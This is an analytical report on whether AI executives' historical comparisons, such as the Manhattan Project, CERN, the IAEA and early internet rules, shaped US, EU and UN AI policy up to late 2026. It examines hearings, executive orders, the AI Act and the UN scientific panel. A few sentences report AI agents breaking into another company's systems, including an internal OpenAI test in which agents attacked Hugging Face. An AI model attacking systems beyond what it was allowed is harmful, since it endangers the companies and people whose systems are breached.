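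Gibbons recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was at the laboratory for an event on AI in science, so Wright could have heard the comparison from him. But Oak Ridge was one of the original project's main sites, so Wright could easily have made the comparison without an AI executive suggesting it.

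In November 2025, Trump signed the order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order differs from the commission's recommendation in nearly every practical respect.

| | Commission's recommendation | Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach AGI first | Use AI to speed up scientific research |
| Who acts | Congress | The president, through the Energy Department |
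| Money | New multi-year funding | Whatever Congress has already made available |
| Role of AI companies | Contractors racing to AGI | Partners supplying models and computing |

Wright's department had to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. It had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show that the platform worked on at least one. These are sensible tasks for a research department, but they would not give the government its own frontier model.

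The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order, as Zhang, in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, points out. Zhang calls the mission an unfunded mandate, which is slightly too strong. Congress had voted $150 million in July 2025 for the department to prepare scientific data and start building AI models, and in December the department announced investments of about $320 million. Set against the roughly $34 billion that the whole Manhattan Project would cost today, the December announcement comes to:

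- $320 million ÷ $34 billion ≈ 0.9 per cent

Zhang also complains about ownership. In the 1940s the government acquired the land, set the agenda and controlled the patents, whereas under Genesis it has to negotiate for private companies' data and computing. A commentary on the legal affairs site CAFE lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners, and notes that officials would settle the terms for owning and commercialising the results only after forming the partnerships.

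CAFE also objects to the choice of precedent. Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the BRAIN Initiative in neuroscience were all large scientific efforts that Congress openly authorised or funded. The BRAIN Initiative, for example, got major funding through a law that allocated $4.8 billion. Any of them would have been a better guide to a peacetime science programme. But a president who compares his order with a wartime project can more easily justify acting without Congress, so the analogy looks more like a way to justify the order than a plan for carrying it out.

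The tests provide little evidence that an AI leader prompted any of this. Altman had compared OpenAI's ambitions with the Manhattan Project as early as 2019, so the timing makes this possible, and the companies had plenty of access to the administration. But the phrase is far too common to trace. Two industry leaders, Schmidt and Wang, had also publicly argued against a crash project in March 2025, eight months before the order. Officials adopted the comparison but not the large amount of public money under one command that made the original project work.

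### The bar on state AI laws

On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that AI would be at least as big as the internet. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said he would soon propose a lighter set of rules modelled on how Congress and President Clinton had treated the early internet. Three days later, Republicans on a House committee published a budget proposal that would bar states from enforcing nearly all their laws on AI models and systems for ten years.

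Congress probably did not copy the internet's rules simply because Altman compared AI with the internet. The budget bill provision appeared three days after the hearing, which is very little time to write and clear one, and Cruz had been praising Clinton's approach for more than a year. Also, when a senator at the hearing asked the witnesses about a ten-year "learning period" for the states, Altman replied that he was not sure what it meant, though he liked the idea of one light-touch federal approach.

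The phrase had come from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, where Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on AI rules in May 2024. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act and a 2004 law that barred federal officials for eight years from regulating passenger safety on private spacecraft. Thierer's paper came a year before the House text, used the same unusual phrase as the senator and proposed the same kind of remedy. He also had ready access to Congress, where he had often testified. On all five tests, he is a more likely source than any chief executive.

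OpenAI urged the White House in March 2025 to shield AI developers from hundreds of state bills, and its request may well have helped the proposal advance. But this was ordinary lobbying, and the case for it didn't depend on a comparison with the internet. The industry was also divided. Amodei argued in the New York Times that June that a ten-year bar was too blunt, given how quickly AI was changing.

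The House proposal went much further than the 1998 tax act, since it would have suspended most state AI regulation for ten years and put no federal safety rules in its place. The House passed the budget bill 215 to 214. In the Senate, Cruz tied the bar to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about children and about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar. Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis voted against removal.

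Supporters of preemption kept trying by other routes.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | White House AI Action Plan | Told agencies to take states' AI rules into account when awarding money |
| December 2025 | Attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill | Congress passed the bill without it |
| December 2025 | Executive order on a national AI framework | Created a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws |
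| March 2026 | White House recommendations for legislation | No law by early December |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Proposed a three-year preemption of state laws |
| December 2026 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | None would override stronger state laws |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the White House documents as part of a consistent effort to remove obstacles in a race with China, and adds that states kept passing AI laws anyway. The defence bill contained AI provisions, but Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes them as rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. The executive order could direct government lawyers to challenge state laws, but it could not cancel them by itself.

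The June 2026 draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first term of the Internet Tax Freedom Act was also three years. The sponsors may have had the act in mind, or they may just have wanted a number that more senators could accept. Unlike the 2025 bar, the draft offered federal duties in return. These were not enough for Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, who said in a comment reported by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

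By December, Hashim and colleagues were calling the absence of preemption from the three leading proposals "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Cruz had not given up on preemption, and in September he told the Senate that federal standards must also address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". But by then he was presenting AI as an economic and ideological race with China instead of comparing it to the internet. He could apparently change the framing and keep the same remedy, which makes it doubtful that the internet comparison was ever essential to it.

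### The call for slower development

The crash project and the bar on state laws suited officials who already wanted to beat China or restrain regulators. In September 2026, AI leaders asked for something the president clearly opposed. The outcome of that request should show whether their public statements can change policy against officials' wishes.

Two days after Amodei's essay, which Altman and Musk backed, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported that Trump thought all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Basu (2026) judged consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year" in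 *Washington's AI paralysis*.

The Senate seemed more responsive, but senators were already working on legislation before the leaders' calls. The majority leader, the Republican John Thune, told reporters that he had spoken with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on the night of the calls about a "path forward" on legislation. Two days before the calls, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. OpenAI had emailed congressional offices the day before Gold's story, urging them to pass a safety law, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Private lobbying may therefore have come before the senators' final push, although Amodei's public appeal did not.

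Other legislators used the moment to advance policies they already wanted. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a measure to ensure developers could shut down their systems. Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), neither of which Amodei had asked for.

On 29 September, the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board to write enforceable standards. It would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected. He said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce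 Department, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

That same day, Trump hosted the heads of the AI companies for lunch. He, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg signed a voluntary accord, described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord differs from what Amodei had requested in his essay.

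| Amodei's request | White House accord |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| Governments require this of every frontier company | Voluntary steps, with a remark that laws may make sense "over time" |
| Slower development of the most advanced models | Controls on how models behave |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcing it and described it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump still opposed. The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* calls it "almost like a constitution", but people can usually go to court over breaches of a constitution. A closer precedent is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after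 the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The act required listed companies to maintain internal controls over their accounts, hire outside auditors to check those controls, and put independent directors in charge of the audit. The accord has the same three layers, but no law requires them.

Enron's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company. Congress therefore restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor might get a lenient audit, and outsiders could not easily tell it from a rigorous one.

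The White House later made the promises more definite. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and publish plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards in place by the end of January and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

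The accord passes some of the tests. Amodei's essay came out 17 days before it, he and the president both signed it, and both texts involve outside checks. But the White House had invited companies to review a safety framework at the start of August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues also found that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. There was also an obvious rival cause, since the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears of AI five weeks before the midterm elections.

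The leaders may well have moved Trump a little, from denying there was a problem to sponsoring a voluntary response to it, but they did not get him to support a law or a slower pace. On the day of the signing he repeated his promise not to stifle the technology and said the race with China would have no "second place". Amodei, standing with him, said that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

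The warnings seem to have been more useful to politicians who already favoured regulation. Schiff could tell colleagues that the industry itself wanted rules. Brian Schatz, who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would really regulate themselves. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, also argued that the companies could not be trusted with the rules, and asked the government to set binding standards and order independent audits. The groups cited the summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers rather than relying on the executives' authority.

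### What case tracing can and cannot show

Case tracing is best at ruling out explanations. A dated draft can prove that a policy was written before the speech that supposedly shaped it, and a budget figure can show that a "Manhattan Project" has a small fraction of the original's money. Case tracing is much weaker at proving that a leader did influence a policy, partly because the test for a channel of influence is too easy to pass when AI companies are in touch with Congress all the time. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable of executives and House members where one congressman compared AI in factories with Star Trek and another wondered whether the "AI race" might end in humanity's destruction. Both could have had those ideas without hearing them from an executive.

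A channel to lawmakers is stronger evidence of influence when it carried specific text. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft of a federal bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. The sponsors of the three December proposals clearly did not adopt the draft's overall approach. They could still have borrowed a definition or an exemption, and a clause-by-clause comparison would show whether they did. People outside Congress and the company can make that comparison only because the draft leaked. Khong's work on Vietnam suggests looking at this level of detail.

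These four prominent cases also cannot show how often leaders' analogies succeed. Licensing, the crash project, the bar on state laws and the slowdown are well documented because they were controversial, and reporters pay most attention to famous comparisons. If a chief executive privately persuaded a committee aide to copy an aviation rule into a minor bill, that success would not appear here. The many analogies that nobody in Washington noticed are missing too.

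The appeals of 2023 and 2026 can be roughly compared. In 2023, leaders asked for licensing and an international agency, and two senators produced a framework that did not become law. In 2026, leaders again asked for outside control, and within three months Congress had several detailed proposals. The difference might be because the later appeals were more specific, but by then AI agents had also broken into another company's systems, the models were far more capable, and voters were more worried. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Amodei gave the July attack as one of his reasons for speaking out, so the dates alone cannot show how much of Congress's response was due to his appeal and how much to the attack.

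## Whether Brussels and the United Nations took up the comparisons

The phrase "Manhattan Project" is too common in Washington to trace to any one speaker. "CERN for AI" is easier to trace because a small group of European scientists used it for years before any senior politician did. The IAEA comparison is also fairly easy to trace, since the UN Secretary-General endorsed the idea of an IAEA for AI four weeks after Altman proposed one to the US Senate.

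### The campaign for a CERN for AI

In 2017, two professors independently proposed modelling AI research on CERN, according to *We Need a CERN for AI* (Rüland, 2025). In June, Gary Marcus told a conference in Geneva that small academic laboratories might not be enough, and that AI could use thousands of scientists working towards a common goal, as at CERN. Marcus had sold a start-up to Uber the year before, but he was speaking as an academic and thought companies' research was too narrow. In October, Philipp Slusallek, a computer scientist at Saarland University in Germany, called for a "CERN for AI" at an OECD conference. Slusallek had trained as a physicist and had dealt with experts from CERN during an earlier European project.

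So two people with the same worry did reach for the same precedent within four months of each other.

In 2018, Slusallek founded a research association called CLAIRE (now CAIRNE) with Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens. In its founding document, CLAIRE asked for a central hub with first-rate computing, where scientists from a network of laboratories would work for limited periods. Not all the founders liked the name "CERN for AI", because people associate CERN with a different field and way of working, and the document mostly uses the name "CLAIRE Hub".

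A rival group of machine-learning researchers, ELLIS, wanted a network modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). ELLIS members saw no need for a central site and feared that one would absorb much of the EU's research money. Rüland points out that EMBL's supporters had promoted it as a CERN for biology.

The campaign made slow progress. Slusallek raised the idea several times in the European Commission's expert group on AI, but the members could not agree on it and left it out of their 2019 reports. In February 2020, a Commission white paper called for a single "lighthouse center" of AI research. CLAIRE took this as a sign that its lobbying had worked, but the Commission then set up several centres and no central one. In 2021, some members of the European Parliament, several of whom Hoos had contacted on CLAIRE's behalf, argued that one facility would achieve more.

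ChatGPT's release in November 2022 revived the campaign. Hoos called the release a Sputnik moment, adding a second historical analogy to the one the campaign already used. CLAIRE and a robotics association later asked for €100 billion over six years.

### How the proposal reached the agenda

Rüland interviewed 19 people between October 2023 and February 2024, mostly computer scientists and EU officials, and collected press articles, policy papers and campaign documents. She used process tracing, which means working back from a known outcome to the steps that led to it. The outcome she explains is that by early 2024 the proposal had reached the EU's informal agenda, the set of ideas that officials are considering, but not the formal agenda of matters they intend to decide.

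In a later summary, *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Rüland identifies three lobbying strategies that helped. CLAIRE's parliamentary strategy was to approach members of the European Parliament directly. Its media strategy was to publish opinion pieces and give interviews in outlets such as Tagesspiegel and Frankfurter Allgemeine. The third strategy, mobilisation, was probably the most important. CLAIRE organised events and spoke at other people's to win over AI researchers, think tanks and the wider public. In all three, it argued that the project would cost more than any one country could pay and should benefit researchers across Europe.

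The study also explains why the proposal stalled. Leading researchers opposed it, which made officials nervous. Two Commission departments shared responsibility for AI and disagreed about who should pay for research facilities. One official said CLAIRE's case lacked "evidence" and "facts", and another interviewee said it needed a proper cost-benefit analysis. Critics also objected to the name, because they found it misleading to compare computing, which can take place anywhere, with a particle collider.

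This is better evidence than most of what exists for Washington, because Rüland could ask the people involved what they had done. But supporters of the plan were more willing to talk than opponents, and seven of the 19 interviewees had ties to CLAIRE, compared with three from ELLIS. Rüland tried to correct for this by asking interviewees to put her in touch with critics. Her interviews also ended five months before the Commission's president compared a planned AI council with CERN, so they cannot show who suggested that comparison to the president.

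The idea clearly came from academic scientists. AI companies were mainly the competitors that CLAIRE wanted Europe to catch up with. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian in October 2023 that he would eventually like to see a CERN for AI safety, but by then the European campaign was more than five years old. Some support later came from the industry. Tremolada reported that Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, signed a manifesto presented in Bologna for a public European AI research centre.

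### What the Commission did with the name

In April 2024, the Commission's scientific advisers recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science, which would give academics computing power, data and training. They presented it as a way of taking the CERN idea forward. Hoos was "thrilled" that the idea was gaining ground but thought the plan lacked ambition, according to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024). He wanted AI for manufacturing and public administration as well as for science. He also said nobody had consulted him, although the academies that reviewed the evidence had spoken to one member of CLAIRE's extended core team.

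Three months later, Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as Commission president, promised a European AI Research Council in her programme, *Europe's Choice* (2024). Countries would pool their resources through the council, an approach she compared to CERN's. She did not use the campaign's slogan there, but she did in February 2025, when she launched a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. She called the plan a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). It included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that CERN let the best minds in the world work together and that she wanted the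 same to happen in the gigafactories.

By the autumn of 2025 the Commission was applying the name to a different project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). It launched RAISE that November with €107 million in research grants, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). Planned calls included €30 million for AI models in areas such as materials science and climate change, and €32 million for automating laboratories. RAISE is a "virtual institute" with no building of its own. Its €107 million is about a tenth of what CERN spends in a year and about a thousandth of what CLAIRE and its partner had asked for.

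Both projects were still at an early stage in late 2026. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories at a total cost of €30 billion, but only about €1 billion was committed (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026). RAISE was still a pilot at the end of August, when the Commission was recruiting its academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon*, 2026). In October, Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and others pledged support, which under the scheme can include computing time, models and training (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026). CERN, whose name the project borrowed, also has a role in RAISE through its agreement with Mistral to train a physics model.

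| | CERN | Gigafactories | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty between governments | An EU regulation and a call for bids | Grants from existing EU programmes |
| Site | One main site, near Geneva | Up to seven | None |
| Who pays | Member states, in proportion to national income | Private investors and governments | The EU, with companies donating resources |
| Who is in charge | A council of member states | The winning consortia | The Commission, with academic advisers |
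| Main purpose | Basic physics research | Computing for companies and scientists | Helping scientists use and develop AI |

Hoos and Irgens complain that the Commission is "playing with words". They list six features that made CERN successful: a treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, a council with one scientific and one political delegate per country, stable long-term funding, a single site that concentrates talent, and visiting scientists who take what they learn back home. They find no "CERN model" in any of the Commission's initiatives.

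The gigafactories fit the list badly. The call for bids, quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), specifies a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", whereas CERN's independence from industry is one of the features that Hoos and Irgens value most. RAISE does better on cooperation between scientists but has no treaty and no guaranteed money after the pilot. Hoos warned in April 2024 that a distributed institute could easily turn into a cheap "rebranding" of existing programmes, and he was largely right. RAISE's grants come from Horizon Europe, the EU's existing research programme, and the Commission is moving another €600 million out of the same programme for the gigafactories.

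However, the Commission has a reasonable case for spreading the work out. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said that scientists had persuaded officials to connect and strengthen what Europe already had, as Science|Business reported in September 2025. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the scientific advisers, argued that every part of Europe would have easy access to a distributed institute, and that a single site was outdated now that people work from home. There are also political reasons, since governments would fight over where to put a central laboratory and the Commission tries to help poorer regions catch up.

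Those arguments work well for RAISE, since a biologist in Copenhagen does not need to be near the chips. They are weaker for training very large models. The Commission plans to put 100,000 chips on one site for that purpose, so it evidently accepts that some of the work has to be done in one place.

A distributed design also does not explain why the Commission left out the treaty. EMBL, the model ELLIS preferred, has six sites in five countries, but governments set it up by treaty and its member states fund it. A European AI institute could have been set up and funded the same way. Legal form and funding matter more than location, because scientists can work around distance much more easily than they can plan a ten-year project on two-year grants.

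The tests of influence suggest that CLAIRE influenced the name officials used. CLAIRE had used the phrase years earlier, the wording is distinctive, and there were several channels to the Commission. There is little evidence that it influenced the remedy, because officials attached the same name to an institute for scientists, a set of commercial data centres and a programme of grants, none of which is the laboratory that CLAIRE wanted.

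### An IAEA for AI at the United Nations

On 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Reuters described this as support for a proposal by some AI executives. Altman had made the same comparison to the Senate on 16 May, and OpenAI's leaders had published it on 22 May. Guterres also said the loudest alarm about AI was coming from the developers who designed it.

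This is probably the clearest case of a senior official taking up an AI leader's comparison. Guterres made it after Altman did, cited the same precedent, supported the same remedy, and showed that he was listening to developers. Scholars had made the comparison before Altman, so Guterres or his staff may have learned it from them. But the timing suggests that the executives at least made it respectable.

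Guterres added that only member states could create such an agency. In July, he gave the Security Council three possible models: the IAEA, which inspects; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which only assesses the evidence.

He then appointed an advisory body of about 40 people, including senior staff of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its final report in September 2024 recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Although the companies had a direct channel through their staff, the body did not, for the time being, recommend the international AI agency that Altman had proposed. The body said that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious.

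Member states promised the panel and the dialogue that same month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they do not deal with military AI.

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva for the two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The findings covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said there was currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. As the dialogue opened, Guterres warned that AI was advancing faster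 than governments could measure or regulate it, according to Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026).

The UN created something much closer to the IPCC than to the IAEA. Some AI leaders had also asked for a body like the IPCC. In the same Guardian interview, Hassabis said the world should start with something like the IPCC and might one day have something like the IAEA. Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also proposed an IPCC for AI that month. But Canada and France had announced plans in 2018 for an AI panel modelled on the IPCC, so the AI leaders were supporting an idea that governments already had.

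### Why advice was easier to agree on than inspection

An inspectorate needs the consent of the countries it inspects. Most frontier AI companies are in the United States and China, so either government could make the inspections nearly useless by refusing them. A panel of scientists can write its report without this consent because it does not need to enter data centres.

The General Assembly can create a panel by resolution, but inspectors with a right of entry would need a treaty that each government ratifies. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and the Assembly approved them by a large majority. An inspectorate created by an Assembly vote would have no right to enter the American companies that Altman had in mind.

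Governments also give up very little by accepting an advisory panel, since they can ignore its advice. Leaving out military AI removed another likely dispute. Few poorer countries can afford their own experts on frontier AI, so they clearly benefit from a panel whose work is available to every government. Unlike the IAEA, an advisory panel can provide this benefit without requiring access in return.

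Advice could still lead to something stronger. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 and agreed the first climate convention four years later. The main obstacle to an AI inspectorate is that governments do not agree on the danger. A panel might help with this, but only if both scientists and governments trust it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

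The panel itself has identified a harder problem: governments need good evidence before they regulate AI, but they may miss their chance if they wait for conclusive evidence. The IPCC could take years over each assessment because the climate changes slowly, but a yearly report on AI could be out of date by the time governments read it. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States does not want global regulation of AI, so better evidence might not be enough.

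### The AI Act and product-safety law

The European Union's AI Act started from the EU's safety rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, not from any of the leaders' favoured precedents. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before Altman's Senate testimony, and it came into force in August 2024.

The Act bans a few uses outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. For uses that it classes as high-risk, the procedure is much the same as for a lift:

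1. The maker checks whether the system's intended use is on the high-risk list, which includes sorting job applications and marking exams.
2. The maker meets requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.
3. The maker confirms that the system complies, in most cases by its own assessment and in some through an outside body.
4. The system gets a CE mark, the same symbol as on a toy, and the maker can sell it anywhere in the EU.
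5. National authorities watch the market and can order a dangerous system off it.

The EU has broad powers to set common rules for goods sold across its borders and had been using this type of law since the 1980s, so its officials did not need a chief executive to suggest the model. In her Paris speech, von der Leyen defended the Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones. American companies make a similar argument for preemption, but the EU wrote common rules to replace the national ones.

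The original draft also looks a lot like what Andrew Ng wanted, since it regulated applications and mostly left the underlying models alone. But Ng made his case to the Senate in late 2023, more than two years after the draft.

After ChatGPT's release, European legislators moved away from that approach and added rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's leaders had proposed a threshold based on capability or compute in May 2023, but the White House also used a compute threshold that October, before European negotiators reached their deal in December. The evidence of ordinary lobbying is stronger. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to treat general-purpose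 systems like its own as high-risk by default, and the final law did not.

The choice of product-safety law as a precedent has still had consequences. That law mainly applies once a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Maas saw this as the weakness in treating AI as a product. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers the internal test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

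## What analysis of hearings and policy texts shows

Researchers who read a whole series of hearings, or count words in thousands of messages, can also find the comparisons that had no effect, which case studies of famous proposals miss. Rachel Leach and Daniel Schiff have each done similar work on AI policy in the United States. Their results bear on whether leaders' historical analogies influence legislators, although neither set out to test this.

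### Three ideas that senators and companies shared

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with the one where Altman asked for licensing. They came to 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote notes on the ideas about AI that recurred. Three ideas came up often among industry witnesses and also among senators:

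- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of climate change and cancer, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell valued AI with human-level abilities at $14 quadrillion or more.
- Nobody can stop AI. Senator Blumenthal compared its development to a gold rush and did not expect a pause to happen.
- AI is a contest between nations, in which American companies stand for American values. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven rules.

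Leach argues that all three protect the industry. Promises of vast future benefits make present harms seem worth accepting, claims that AI is inevitable make a law to slow it seem pointless, and appeals to patriotism make strict rules seem foreign.

The paper's methods section and appendix both have 21 witnesses, but its discussion has sixteen, ten of them industry representatives. The correct number is 21, because the appendix lists that many names and its witnesses for the second hearing match those in Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*. Eight of the 21 have only a technology-industry label, and three more, including Gary Marcus, have both that label and an academic or research one. The industry's share was therefore between 38 and 52 per cent, which is large but does not support Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly" represented it. The fourth hearing, on journalism, had no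 witness from a technology company.

Leach quotes typical passages for each idea but doesn't report how many passages expressed it, so inevitability could have come up ten times or a hundred. Leach was also looking for ideas that rest on faith in technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, which made it easier to miss ideas that senators pressed on the companies.

Leach overstates the effect of the second idea, since people can believe that AI is coming anyway and still want to regulate it heavily. Because Blumenthal and Altman both thought a pause was the wrong answer, Leach concludes that neither would consider limiting the companies. But Altman asked for licences at the first hearing, and Blumenthal proposed them that September.

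The paper also gives Leach's opinion that AI models copy patterns without learning or understanding anything, and that AI will never live up to the industry's promises. The analysis of hearings doesn't test either claim, and both are much harder to defend now than they were in 2023. But the finding that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways doesn't depend on them, and would hold even if everything the witnesses said about AI's benefits turned out to be true.

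### Who mentioned the genie first

Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, as saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach then says that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, quoting him as saying "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". This reads as though Booker had picked up the metaphor from the industry.

Booker said it four months earlier, at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023. Dally testified at the third, on 12 September, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* transcript. Dally probably didn't get it from Booker either, because people say this about almost every new technology that worries them.

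They also wanted different remedies. Booker next asked Marcus how Congress should set up an agency. Dally argued that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, and that governments could regulate how people deploy and use AI, according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. Their wording matches, but the order of their statements doesn't fit industry influence.

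Leach's other examples have similar problems. To show that senators repeated the industry's hopes without its caveats, Leach contrasts Altman's careful statement about cancer and climate change with a more confident one that Blumenthal made in July. But Blumenthal had already listed curing cancer among AI's promises when he opened the first hearing, before any witness spoke. Leach also places a remark by Dally about preserving America's lead at that hearing, where Dally did not testify. His testimony came four months after Senator Chris Coons expressed concern in May about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

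### The precedents at one hearing

The official record of the first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), also shows the order in which historical comparisons came up. This table covers ten that speakers used as a guide to AI or its regulation.

| Precedent | Who raised it first | What others did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Blumenthal | Marcus and several senators called it a mistake to avoid; Altman said AI was different |
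| Printing press | Hawley | Altman and Welch repeated it |
| Atom bomb | Hawley | Blumenthal and Graham mentioned it, but no witness did |
| CERN | Marcus | Durbin and Coons referred to it in questions |
| Human Genome Project | Blumenthal | Nobody took it up |
| IAEA | Altman | Blumenthal named it among agencies with many failures |
| Licences for nuclear plants | Graham | Welch repeated it, and Altman called it "a great analogy" |
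| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Coons | Nobody took it up |
| Approval of medicines | Marcus | Kennedy was unsure, and Blumenthal listed the regulator's failures |
| Car safety agencies | Booker | Christina Montgomery of IBM accepted that AI might need something similar |

Senators introduced seven of the ten analogies and Marcus two. Altman, the head of an AI company, introduced only the IAEA, and the one senator who later mentioned it by name was complaining about regulators. Graham did respond to the idea of a world organisation, though, saying it would never work properly without China. Altman then said it didn't necessarily have to be a world organisation, as long as there were controls with global effect.

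The most popular precedent among the senators was social media. Six of the 13 present, from both parties, said or implied that Congress had mishandled it and should do better with AI. Altman, the best-known AI leader in the room, resisted the comparison, telling Senator Amy Klobuchar that "this is not social media" and that AI needed a different response.

A single hearing can't show who influenced whom, and the order of speaking is a poor guide. Senators make their opening statements before the witnesses, so they get the first chance to make any obvious comparison. Some had also already heard from Altman. Blumenthal said he had talked to Altman privately and quoted one of his earlier warnings about superhuman AI, and Booker recalled sitting down with him. The transcript doesn't show whether Hawley came up with the printing press comparison himself, read it in a newspaper or heard it from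 someone in the industry.

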